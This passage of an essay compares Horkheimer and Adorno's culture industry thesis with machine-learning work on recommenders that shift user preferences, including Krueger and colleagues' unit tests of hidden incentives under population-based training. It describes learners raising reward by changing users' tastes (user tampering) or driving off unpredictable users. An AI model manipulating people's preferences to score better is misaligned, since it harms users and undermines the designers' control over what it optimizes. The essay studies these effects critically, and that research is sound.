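# Manufactured preferences: the culture industry thesis and preference shift in recommender systems

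## How a system can shape the preferences it serves

A music recommendation service can change the tastes it is meant to serve. Suppose that slow electronic tracks make up a tenth of what a service plays to one listener in January and half by June. At first she skips most of them, but by June she plays them to the end and looks for more. The company publishes its listeners' play counts, including hers, as proof that it gives people what they want. The counts are accurate, and she does like the tracks. But this is weak evidence that the service responded to her taste rather than shaped it, because the company chose what she heard in the months before she liked them.

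A manufactured preference is a want that a system produces and then satisfies. In the 1940s two German philosophers, Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, argued that commercial mass culture produces the demand its makers claim only to satisfy. Since about 2019 machine-learning researchers have shown, mostly in simulation, that recommenders, systems that choose which items to show each user, can do something similar. A recommender trained to hold people's attention can score better by changing what its users want instead of serving them better. The two arguments sound alike, but it is harder to say whether the older one anticipated the newer. One difficulty is that the number of times an item is played can rise for several quite different reasons.

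### Four ways for a play count to rise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers X to Y. The listener's preference is therefore a judgement, and inferring it from a play count, which records her behaviour, needs an argument. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists equating the two among the faults that critics have found in research on recommenders. In the listener's case, at least four things could have happened between January and June.

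The service may simply have got better at predicting her taste. Perhaps she liked slow electronic music all along, the January selections were poor, and six months of data on her skips and replays have since improved the recommendations.

Or she may have learned what is on offer, having never heard of half these musicians. Similarly, she may have learned about her own tastes. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, illustrate this with celeriac, which one of them expected to dislike until she tried it. In their model, a consumer has a fixed true taste for every good but does not know it until she has eaten at least a "nibble". Each nibble means giving up something she already knows, so there are goods she never tries. She tries the foods she overrates and corrects herself, but she avoids the ones she underrates, so her remaining mistakes tend to be pessimistic. Their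 online experiment found this lingering pessimism, along with more error in learning than the theory predicts. A listener gives up almost nothing to sample a song on a music service, so the service could raise play counts a good deal just by correcting misplaced pessimism. This counts as discovery only if she already had a settled taste, which Delaney and colleagues take as an axiom.

The audience may also have changed, though this affects only the company's published totals. Suppose that 40 of a service's 100 listeners like slow electronic music and finish 80 percent of the tracks, while the other 60 finish 20 percent. If the service plays everyone the same number of tracks, the overall completion rate is 44 percent. If half of the 60 then leave, the rate rises to 54 percent even though nobody's taste has changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj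 and Leike, 2020) gives a more troubling example, in which a media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive off moderates, and its recommender will score the result as an improvement.

The remaining possibility is that she wants something she did not want before. If none of the 100 listeners leaves, but 17 of the 60 come to like the music as much as the original 40 do, the completion rate is again 54 percent. The company therefore cannot tell from its total whether listeners left or changed their preferences. In machine learning notation, departures change $P(x)$, the mix of users, while conversions change $P(y \mid x)$, the response of a given user.

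Following the same people over time rules out a changing audience as the explanation. Separating the other three explanations requires more evidence, ideally from a group of comparable listeners to whom the service played something else. Tastes also drift on their own, and play counts don't show how a listener's tastes would have changed without the service's influence (her baseline).

### The assumption that tastes are fixed

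Economists and machine-learning engineers have commonly assumed a change of taste away. The best-known defence of doing so comes from the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, who proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, as much a given as the Rocky Mountains. One of their test cases is very close to the listener's. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that his taste need not move at all. On their account people do not consume music directly. They use it to produce "appreciation", $M$, out of time and skill:

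$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \ldots, E_j)$$

Here $t_j$ is the time spent on music in period $j$, $S_j$ is the listener's accumulated "music capital" and $E_j$ is the effect of education. Past listening builds up the capital, which makes each further hour yield more appreciation. The effective price of appreciation falls, so she consumes more of it, although her utility function hasn't changed.

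Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove the thesis directly, and they defend it by its usefulness in explaining behaviour. It is a respectable accounting method, but it does little to defend the streaming company. In their model, the household chooses its own listening and counts the effect on later enjoyment as a return on investment. A streaming service picks the tracks, so it strongly influences which capital the listener accumulates. Whether the result is called a new skill or a new taste, the listener's demand in June still depends on what the company supplied in the spring.

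In machine learning, the assumption that preferences are fixed is built into the algorithms. Matrix factorisation, a method that became prominent through a prize contest Netflix launched in 2006, starts from a mostly empty table of users and items. It fills the gaps by estimating a few hidden attributes of the items (how funny or informative a film is, say) and the weight each user gives them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that this treats the whole table as constant over time. It also notes that contextual bandits, which learn by trying out recommendations and observing the response, model that response as a noisy function of a static list of numbers representing the user's preferences. If the recommendations are changing the user, the model cannot represent that side effect. Krueger and colleagues object more generally to the textbook assumption that data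 points come independently from one unchanging distribution. In theory, this assumption excludes what they call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs.

The assumption that preferences are fixed has weakened. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses timestamped records of real engagement to follow interests as they strengthen, fade or reverse. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of personalised systems over long histories, links every preference change to a recorded life event. But software can track changing preferences without anyone asking how much of the change it caused. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up that question, starting from the premise that interaction shapes preferences, and proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift them.

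### What recommenders predict

According to an essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, most major recommenders predict how a user will respond to an item from how similar users responded to similar items. A fast filter first cuts the catalogue down to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each, and the service ranks them by that estimate, adjusting for variety and other factors. Age and location help with new users, but past behaviour soon matters far more.

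This response is engagement, a score based only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicking, liking or watching. Facebook has used a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, when it switched to expected viewing time because misleading thumbnails had become so common. Companies can measure engagement immediately for every item. They also care about other outcomes, including revenue and whether people come back, but they have no good way to trace those to a single recommendation.

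Recommender systems are poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts the share of recommended posts that users engage with below 1 percent on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. The same systems are good at finding what will catch on with many people or within a niche. Because predictions for individuals have plenty of room to improve, a rise in engagement doesn't by itself show that tastes have changed.

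The score also doesn't show when a user's tastes have changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided she stayed engaged. They write her preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, describe an item by a matching list $x_t$, and take its value to her as the product $u_t^\top x_t$. This product rises when the recommender finds an item that suits her preferences, but also when her preferences move towards the kind of item the service has plenty of. Nobody can observe $u_t$ directly, and inferring it from her choices requires a further assumption about how people choose.

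### Short and long horizons

Which of the two routes a recommender takes depends partly on how far ahead its training looks. Reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and reward, makes this explicit. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and passes to a new state. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward. For the music service, the state is the listener's condition, of which the software sees only the history of plays and skips. The action is the next selection, and the reward might be 1 whenever she plays a track to the end. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count:

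$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the learner is myopic and optimizes only for the response to its present choice. A long-horizon learner, with $\gamma$ closer to 1, also optimizes for later responses.

An invented example shows how a myopic learner and a long-horizon learner differ. Over three evenings, a service plays a listener one track a night, either a familiar song or a slow electronic track. She finishes the familiar song with probability 0.6. She finishes the electronic track with probability only 0.4 on the first evening, but hearing it raises that probability to 0.8 on the next two. A myopic learner compares 0.6 with 0.4 and plays the familiar song. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, three familiar songs give about 1.63 expected discounted finishes and three electronic tracks about 1.77, so a long-horizon learner plays the electronic tracks.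 They become the better choice when $\gamma$ exceeds roughly 0.62.

This calculation does not refer to taste. The system can learn to change a listener's preferences without a theory of the listener's mind, and without its engineers intending the change. The jump from 0.4 to 0.8 could even be a discovery, as in the celeriac example, and the reward would be the same. Researchers call it user tampering when a recommender learns to change users' preferences because the change raises its later reward.

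Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic and training for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work from YouTube and Meta. A myopic system can still change its users, because its recommendations affect them even though its training doesn't reward that effect. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them.

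### What would count as anticipation

Horkheimer (1895–1973) directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the centre of the school of social thought called critical theory. His friend and collaborator Adorno (1903–1969) was a philosopher and sociologist who had also trained as a musician. Both spent the Second World War in exile in the United States. In 1944 they circulated *Philosophical Fragments* among friends and colleagues, and in 1947 published a revised version as *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. One chapter concerns the "culture industry", their name for commercially organised mass culture (film, radio, magazines, popular music), which they saw as a single system. Amazon's recommender, the first large and widely known one online, appeared about half a century later.

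Historians of science have good reason to distrust claims that an early writer foresaw a later discovery. The French philosopher of science Georges Canguilhem, in *A Vital Rationalist*, borrows the phrase "precursor virus" for the habit of making such claims. For example, the physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond announced in 1858 that Descartes had already described the reflex, both the word and the idea. Canguilhem checked the passages and found that Descartes uses the expression "reflected spirits" only once in all his work, to explain a kind of behaviour that is not strictly a reflex. Canguilhem wants proof that two thinkers asked the same question for the same reasons, with the same guiding concepts defined within the same system, before anyone says that one anticipated the other.

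Horkheimer and Adorno had no concept of a reward or a policy, so they fail that test regardless of what they wrote, which makes it too strict to be informative here. Going by similar wording would be too lax, as the Descartes case shows. A usable standard lies in between: an earlier thesis anticipates a later finding to the extent that its proponents named the effect, here that people come to want what the system supplies; described the process behind it in enough detail for someone to look for it; gave the conditions under which it occurs, and so also where it should be absent; and committed themselves to some observation that would count against it. The answer can therefore be partial. If Horkheimer and Adorno supplied the effect and little else, they only asserted something that resembles the finding.

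The fourth question is the easiest to skip. For the listener, a contrary observation might come from an experiment in which the service plays slow electronic tracks to randomly chosen people for six months and finds that they like the music no better than people who heard none. A thesis that fits this result and the opposite one equally well fails the question.

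## Horkheimer and Adorno: mass culture produces its own demand

The film studios and radio networks of the 1940s defended their products much as the streaming company defends its recommendations, by saying that the public was buying them and so was getting what it wanted. Horkheimer and Adorno answer that defence in *The Culture Industry* (Adorno and Horkheimer, 1944), a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. They give no surveys or sales figures, and in the book's original preface they call the chapter even more fragmentary than the others (translated in Horkheimer and Adorno, 2002). The reader has to piece the argument together from passages that also contain insults, remarks on Donald Duck and asides on Kant, but it concedes more to the industry than its reputation suggests.

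### The industry's defence and the reply

According to Horkheimer and Adorno, the culture industry's defenders first point to technology. They argue that a few production centres have to supply millions of people, which requires planning and identical goods. The defenders add that the standards originally came from consumers' needs, which is why people accept them with so little resistance.

Horkheimer and Adorno reply in one sentence, which the two English translations render differently. John Cumming's, in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (Horkheimer and Adorno, 1972), has "The result is the circle of manipulation and retroactive need", which binds the system together more and more tightly. This could almost be read as another claim by the industry's defenders, because it comes straight after a list of them. Jephcott's translation opens the sentence with "In reality", which marks it as a rebuttal.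 Jephcott is more accurate here, since the German phrase is *in der Tat*, "in fact". German commentators also read the sentence as a rebuttal. The theologian Große-Kracht, in *Das Prinzip des Immergleichen und die Verdopplung der Realität*, presents the circle as Horkheimer and Adorno's counterclaim to the producers, although his quotation has "consciousness" where both English versions have "need". Raupach (2013), in *Culture Industry as the manipulation of intentions to act*, also takes it as their own description of society.

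"Retroactive" translates *rückwirkend*, literally "working back". Supply produces a need, which then becomes a reason for the supply. Große-Kracht explains that by responding to the audience's wishes in a particular way, the industry creates new and altered wishes that depend on what it offers. A studio can therefore respond perfectly to demand while also shaping it.

Horkheimer and Adorno accept that the demand is real. The public, they write, "ostensibly and actually" favours the system, but its approval "is a part of the system and not an excuse for it". The translations differ here too. In Cumming's, the industry submits to a vote it has itself "inspired", and in Jephcott's, to one it has "rigged". Only "inspired" fits the argument, because a rigged vote misreports what voters want, whereas these voters sincerely want what they have learned to want.

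Horkheimer and Adorno make their largest concession when they explain how the circle began. Amusement is older than the industry that sells it, and film companies expanded after a reorganisation shortly before the First World War that consisted precisely in accepting the public's needs as the box office recorded them. The standard forms, such as the sketch, the problem film and the hit song, represent the average taste of the late liberal period, when many firms still competed. The large companies then imposed that average as a norm. So the strongest version of the thesis is that Hollywood took tastes people already had, averaged them, and held supply at the average until people had little occasion to want anything else. This is a more modest claim than "manufactured need" suggests, and it makes manufacture a matter of degree.

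### What reaches the audience

People can only approve of what they are offered. According to Horkheimer and Adorno, talent scouts and studio competitions absorb any spontaneity in the radio audience and select performers who already fitted in long before they were put on show. Executives agree, or are at least equally determined, to let nothing through that differs from their own rules, their picture of the consumer or, above all, themselves. Studios distrust a script that isn't backed by a best-seller. The studios depend on the banks, and the most powerful broadcasting company depends on the electrical industry. Horkheimer and Adorno treat all this as part of an "economic mechanism of selection". Whether such a mechanism would explain why tastes end up where they do is a separate question.

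None of this requires a conspiracy. An executive who turns down an odd script because odd scripts lose money is doing his job. But the film is never made, so the industry has no receipts to show that anyone would have wanted it. This is the best point in the argument, and it doesn't depend on how good the films that did get made are.

Some unusual work still gets made. Horkheimer and Adorno argue that Orson Welles's departures from the tricks of the trade are calculated and strengthen the rules. This explanation is too convenient, because if conventional films and Welles's films both confirm the system, no film could count as evidence against their thesis.

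Horkheimer and Adorno are more helpful about where the filter was weaker. In Germany before fascism, the state and the cities shielded universities, leading theatres, orchestras and museums from the market, and respectable publishers carried authors who brought them little besides the respect of connoisseurs. This implies that the effect should have been smaller there than in the United States. However, they use the contrast only to explain what artists could produce. They never ask whether German audiences, who had more on offer, came to want different things from American audiences.

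Audiences did have some choice. Research departments divided consumers by income into red, green and blue areas on their charts, and companies supplied a grade of product for each, such as A and B films or magazines at different prices. Everyone was supposed to choose, as if spontaneously, the category made for his type. Horkheimer and Adorno compare the differences between the grades to those between Chrysler's and General Motors' cars, which they consider basically illusory. If they are right, a person's choice shows which grade he takes, but not whether he would prefer something that isn't on the chart. But they assert that the differences are trivial without explaining how anyone could show that a viewer who cares very much whether she gets Greta Garbo or Mickey Rooney is mistaken.

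### Training and tiredness

Horkheimer and Adorno argue that people like what mass culture offers partly because it has trained them. Limits on choice do not explain this liking. A sound film moves so fast that a viewer has to be quick and observant to follow it, and she misses something if she stops to think. She keeps up because earlier films have taught her what to expect, and in time she reacts automatically. A practised listener can also guess from the first notes how a hit song will continue, and feels flattered when the guess is right.

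This describes a learning process, even though Horkheimer and Adorno place the cause in the products themselves and say there is no need to look for psychological mechanisms. It could be tested, since someone new to the cinema should react less automatically than a regular filmgoer. But the training explains why people follow films easily, not why they want to see more of them.

Horkheimer and Adorno trace the demand for mass culture to working conditions. "Amusement under late capitalism is the prolongation of work", they write. People look for entertainment to escape a mechanised job and recover enough strength to face it again. Entertainment must require no effort, so it follows familiar patterns, and its standardised sequences end up resembling the job people were trying to forget.

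But here the factory creates the want and the studio satisfies it, whereas a manufactured preference requires one system to do both. Hollywood may simply have sold rest to many people who were already tired. Horkheimer and Adorno would answer that studio and factory belong to one economic order, and Raupach also finds the circle most plausible when "system" means society as a whole. On his reading, the purpose is to get people to act in ways that keep society going, and their wants are only a means to that. This reading is coherent, but nobody could test a claim about society as a whole by studying films and audiences.

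Horkheimer and Adorno make one testable prediction. If most radio stations and cinemas closed, they suggest, consumers would probably not lose very much and would feel no great urge to go back to them. Many customers had not come for the film anyway. The housewife wanted a few hours in the dark with nobody watching her, and the unemployed wanted somewhere cool in summer and warm in winter. Buying a ticket is therefore poor evidence of wanting to see the film. The prediction also implies that the wants themselves are shallow and fade without constant supply. If the public still craved films years after the cinemas closed, that would count against the thesis.

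### "On Popular Music"

Adorno had already given a much more specific account for music in "On Popular Music", an essay he wrote in English with the assistance of George Simpson and published in 1941. He spent his first years in America on a radio research project directed by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. The essay is the closest he came to a step-by-step account of how a preference forms.

The essay starts from standardisation, by which Adorno means that the form of a hit is settled before anyone writes it. The chorus has thirty-two bars, and the melody stays within an octave and one note. Songs come in recognised types, such as the mother song, the novelty song or the lament for a lost girl, and the harmony always resolves where the listener expects. Adorno argues that a theme in Beethoven gets its meaning from its place in the whole movement, so a listener who doesn't follow the movement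 misses the meaning of the theme. In a hit, one detail could replace another without changing the structure. Adorno distinguishes standardisation from simplicity, granting that the early Viennese classics are rhythmically simpler than stock jazz arrangements. Nor does standardisation depend mainly on the number of bars. Horkheimer and Adorno later remark that the industry would sooner accept a song that breaks the thirty-two-bar rule than one with a single hidden harmony outside the idiom.

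Adorno traces the standards to competition. When one song did well, others copied it, and the most successful patterns became fixed rules once a few large companies controlled the business. Like the concession about the box office, this account of music gives the audience's own taste a part in setting the standards.

Songs identical in every respect would not sell, so the industry also needs pseudo-individualisation, small variations that make standardised products seem to offer free individual choice. Adorno's main example is jazz improvisation. The soloist appears to invent freely, but his break has to fill a set number of bars over a set harmony. A "dirty" note excites listeners only because they hear the correct note behind it. Adorno makes a similar point about the labels "sweet" and "swing" for bands, which encouraged people to take sides between products that he thought barely differed.

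Plugging was the music trade's word for repeating a song on air until listeners accepted it. Adorno thought almost any song could succeed this way if publishers, well-known bands, radio and film all promoted it. The song needed one feature to distinguish it from other hits and had to be conventional otherwise.

He then describes what happens to a listener who keeps hearing the same song. At first it seems vaguely familiar, and then she places it. Naming it gives her a sense of company, since many other people know a song with a known title. Next she notices that she knows it, and the knowledge feels like a possession, something she can whistle whenever she likes. Finally she credits the song with the pleasure she takes in owning it, so recognizing it leads her to think it is good.

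The theory depends on the last step. Adorno had put it more bluntly in a 1938 essay on the fetish character in music, where he wrote that liking a hit is almost the same as recognising it. In both essays he claims that the listener's pleasure is real but that she is wrong about its source. If so, repetition should make people like a song largely regardless of how good it is. Experimenters could test this claim in a laboratory, unlike most of what he wrote about mass culture.

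### One song, from publisher to listener

Suppose a New York publisher in 1940 picks a ballad out of a pile because it sounds like last year's hits, with an unexpected turn in the middle eight. Adorno argues that publishers choose this way because imitation is safer for them, and he points to the similarities between hits in the sheet music. But he only assumes that some of the rejected songs would have found an audience if anybody had promoted them.

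An arranger adds a muted trumpet and a few blue notes. A musician can again verify from the score that these additions leave the form unchanged, but Adorno assumes that they make no real difference and that listeners think they do. A dance-band enthusiast might reply that the trumpet is a real difference because it is what she came to hear.

The publisher's agents now persuade bandleaders to play the ballad on the radio, and by June a listener in Ohio is hearing it twice a day. The argument is strongest here. Nobody had heard the song before, so the first hundred broadcasts cannot have been a response to demand for it. But Adorno also assumes that the broadcasts, rather than the tune, made it a hit, and publishers did not plug songs at random. Suppose a publisher owns 50 songs and plugs the 10 his staff like best. Six of those succeed (60 percent), but only 1 of the other 40 does (2.5 percent).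 Some of the gap may be due to plugging and some to the staff's ability to recognize a good tune, and we can't tell from these figures alone how much each contributed.

By July the listener likes the ballad. Adorno supports the step from recognition to liking with a plausible description of an experience that most people have had. He assumes that she is mistaken about why she enjoys the song. She may instead have needed several hearings to find out what was in it, much as the diners in Delaney and colleagues' model need a nibble before they know their own taste. Both accounts predict that she will like the ballad more as she rehears it, but they differ about dull songs. If she is discovering what a song is like, more hearings should put her off a dull one, whereas on Adorno's account they should make her like it more.

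A listener buys a heavily promoted record, and the publisher cites the sale as proof of what the public wants and looks for something similar. Adorno is right that the sale is not independent evidence, since the publisher's own campaign helped cause it. But he has not shown that each round of this cycle leaves tastes narrower than before. Hits also go stale, sometimes within months. Adorno's explanation is that listeners resent being made to like a song and take revenge by laughing at it once the pressure eases. Perhaps they do, but they may also just be bored with it.

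### Adorno's second thoughts

In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, a 1963 radio talk, Adorno explains that early drafts of the book had used the term "mass culture". He and Horkheimer changed it to "culture industry" so that nobody would think of a culture rising spontaneously from the masses. He keeps the central claim that the customer is the industry's object and not its king, even though the industry could hardly exist without adapting to its customers. He also warns against taking "industry" too literally. The word refers to standardised products, such as the Western, and to rationalised distribution. Film-making resembles factory work in some ways, but individual forms of production survive.

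In one passage, Adorno writes that the industry duplicates and reinforces the mentality of the masses, which it presumes to be given and unchangeable, without ever considering how that mentality might change. This shifts the accusation, or at least its emphasis, to keeping tastes fixed. It fits the 1944 account of an average frozen into a norm, but the harm is harder to observe than a change in taste. If a company keeps someone's taste from developing, identifying the harm requires knowing how her taste would have developed otherwise, and Adorno gives no way to find that out.

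He also acknowledges that consumers see through the business. He says they half doubt what the industry does for them but want the deception anyway, because life would be intolerable without even these poor satisfactions. The 1944 chapter, in a passage Große-Kracht quotes, already describes consumers who compulsively imitate cultural goods while seeing through them. The thesis therefore never required a gullible public, so an interview in which listeners scoff at the hit parade would not refute it.

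Adorno admits that research had not yet produced an airtight case for the regressive effects of particular products. He thinks an imaginative experiment could produce one, more successfully than the financial interests would like. In the meantime he is willing to assume the effect "without hesitation", on the ground that steady drops hollow the stone. But his critics were asking whether repeated exposure does have this effect, and the proverb doesn't answer them. If people have not wholly accepted the world as the industry presents it, he attributes this to a deep unconscious mistrust. He therefore has an explanation for people who seem unaffected, but he does not describe a result that would prove him wrong. In a preface of 1969, Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that they no longer stood by everything in the book, though they left the text almost untouched.

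### The charge of elitism

Many readers have suspected that the theory mostly expresses distaste. Adorno admired Schönberg and disliked jazz, and they suspect he could not believe anyone would freely choose dance music. J. M. Bernstein states the charge of elitism in his introduction to *The Culture Industry*, a later collection of Adorno's essays that shares the chapter's title.

Horkheimer and Adorno anticipated the charge of elitism. Their 1944 preface denies that the issue is "culture as a value", which they leave to critics of civilisation such as Aldous Huxley and José Ortega y Gasset. In the chapter, they refuse to call light entertainment a form of decadence. Serious art, they say, kept itself pure by excluding the lower classes, and people whose lives make a mockery of seriousness have every reason to want distraction. They speak kindly of the circus, farce and the nonsense of the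 Marx Brothers. They object to a system that forces art and amusement into one formula and spoils both. In the 1963 talk, Adorno directs the charge at the industry, which he says makes people into masses and then despises them, as when American producers say that their films must take account of the level of eleven-year-olds.

This is a fair statement of Horkheimer and Adorno's aim, but their tone does not fit it. They write of the common people's misplaced love for the wrong done to them, and they expect the closing of the cinemas to disappoint mainly the slow-witted. Their verdict on the products is also open to dispute. Many critics rank Orson Welles's films as great art, and if they are right, the filter let through better work than the theory allows.

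The charge of snobbery does less damage to the claim about demand. Someone who loves the ballad can still accept that she would never have cared for it without two broadcasts a day. Nor does a song's worthlessness show that its fans were manipulated, since people can like bad songs without being manipulated. Adorno tends to confuse judging the songs with explaining the demand for them, and he concludes from their sameness that nobody would want them unless somebody had created the demand. His snobbery, where he shows it, makes that conclusion seem too obvious to need evidence.

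## Learners that change their own data: auto-induced distributional shift

Adorno's music publisher knew he was promoting a song, but a recommender can reshape its audience without anyone at the company intending it. A program that predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at predicting what people will click or by making people easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues raised this problem at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, and the 2020 paper on hidden incentives sets it out with definitions and experiments. In the later paper, Krueger and colleagues call the second method a form of cheating if the designers wanted the first. But the designers asked only for accuracy, without saying how to achieve it, and they could hardly list every unacceptable method in advance.

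### Changing the audience and changing its tastes

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. A recommender can cause covariate shift, a change in the mix of users, and concept shift, a change in how a given user responds. ADS excludes changes with other causes, such as the arrival of snow after a crash-prediction program was trained on summer data.

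A recommender can get many more likes by causing covariate shift. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whose sessions end the first time they dislike something. The first type likes category A 95 percent of the time and the second type only 10 percent, while both like category B about 80 percent of the time. A myopic recommender always shows category B, which is more likely to get the next like, and gets about 4 likes per user. A recommender that always shows category A gets 9.55, although no user's tastes have changed. The first type now gives 19 likes on average, which more than makes up for the second type, whose average falls from about 4.3 to 0.1. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average number of likes "social welfare", so by their measure the service is more than twice as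 good, even though half of its users get almost nothing from it.

Concept shift is closer to a manufactured preference. Krueger and colleagues' example is the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a fake news story if they have seen it before. They presume that readers will then take more interest in such stories. This is plausible but a separate claim, since someone can believe a story without wanting more like it.

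Krueger and colleagues stress that ADS is not bad in itself. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to make its own predictions false by prompting drivers to brake. They also don't want to stop people's preferences from changing in response to good arguments or evidence. They object to a learner raising its score through changes that its designers did not want, but the definition of ADS does not specify which changes those are.

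### Incentives that a learner does not act on

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. They call it revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If some readers of a news service are easier to predict than others, a recommender scored on its predictions has an incentive to drive the unpredictable ones away. A myopic learner is not trained on how its choices affect who comes back, so the incentive stays hidden. If engineers later add a training procedure that does pick up this effect, they may reveal the incentive without noticing, because they have not changed the score. Even then the learner may not pursue it, perhaps because it cannot learn which articles drive people away.

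This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A learner that leaves its users alone may lack the skill to exploit them. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so easy that any learner should act on the incentive if it is revealed. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

### A game against one's own last move

One test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward at step $t$ is

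$$R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $a_t$ is the present move and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. This gives four possible rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1, whatever it did last time. Constant defection gives a reward of −1/2 per step, and constant cooperation gives 0. Cooperation is better for any learner with a discount factor $\gamma$ above 1/2, but a learner with $\gamma = 0$ should always defect.

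A learner passes this prisoner's dilemma test by defecting. Cooperating means accepting a lower reward now in exchange for easier conditions later, as a music service does if it plays a listener tracks she doesn't yet like because she will come to like them. If a learner meant to be myopic cooperates, its training has not made it myopic.

The other test is an ordinary prediction task. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and therefore predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's entire variance from the error at the next step. If that variance exceeds 0.25, a learner that looks ahead should guess just above 0.5 every time.

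Standard training methods passed both tests. In the game, the learner was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. With $\gamma = 0$, it learned to defect.

### Why selecting the best learners reveals the incentive

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, PBT replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It then randomly alters settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each learner adjusts after an error. This selection forms an outer loop around each learner's ordinary training. Engineers use PBT to find good settings, but it also copies whatever behaviour the successful learners have picked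 up.

Large populations trained with PBT often failed both tests, even though every learner still trained myopically. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and more frequent selection gives that learner more chances to spread.

PBT may produce cooperation partly because its outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period than their own training does. This can't be the full explanation, because PBT produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to be in good conditions.

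They illustrate this with five cooperating learners, each playing its own copy of the game. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step the new defector earns 1/2, but the original one earns −1/2 because its own previous move now lowers its payoff. If we follow the payoffs further, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and within a few steps copies of cooperators replace both defectors. Selection favours cooperation, without any learner planning ahead, because defecting lowers a learner's own payoff at the next step.

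Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to check that each explanation could work alone. In the first, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximised total reward over a set number of steps. Learners cooperated only when that number was greater than one, so optimising over a longer period is enough to reveal the incentive.

The second experiment used Q-learning without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. This learner had a discount factor of zero and made a random move 10 percent of the time. It failed in three of the first five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. This could happen because its estimates took no account of its previous move. While the learner mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 1/2, so the estimate for defection rises above the one for cooperation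 and the learner switches. Repeated defection then earns −1/2 a step, so the estimate for defection falls and the learner goes back to cooperating.

The Q-learning result is weaker than it first appears because it depends on starting conditions that Krueger and colleagues chose to make failure possible. They set up the learner as if it had previously defected with a bad result, and began the game as if it had just cooperated. In a larger set of 30 runs, it failed to learn to defect in 10. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting $\gamma = 0$ doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often non-myopic behaviour would occur in practice.

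Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating should not improve a learner's chances of being selected by PBT. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, although populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

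### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a level of loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. When a reader of type $x$ visits, the recommender puts an article of some type $\hat{y}$ at the top of the page. Her type's loyalty $g_x$ and its interest in that kind of article, $W_{x,\hat{y}}$, then change as follows:

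$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat{y}}, \qquad W_{x,\hat{y}} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat{y}} + \alpha_2$$

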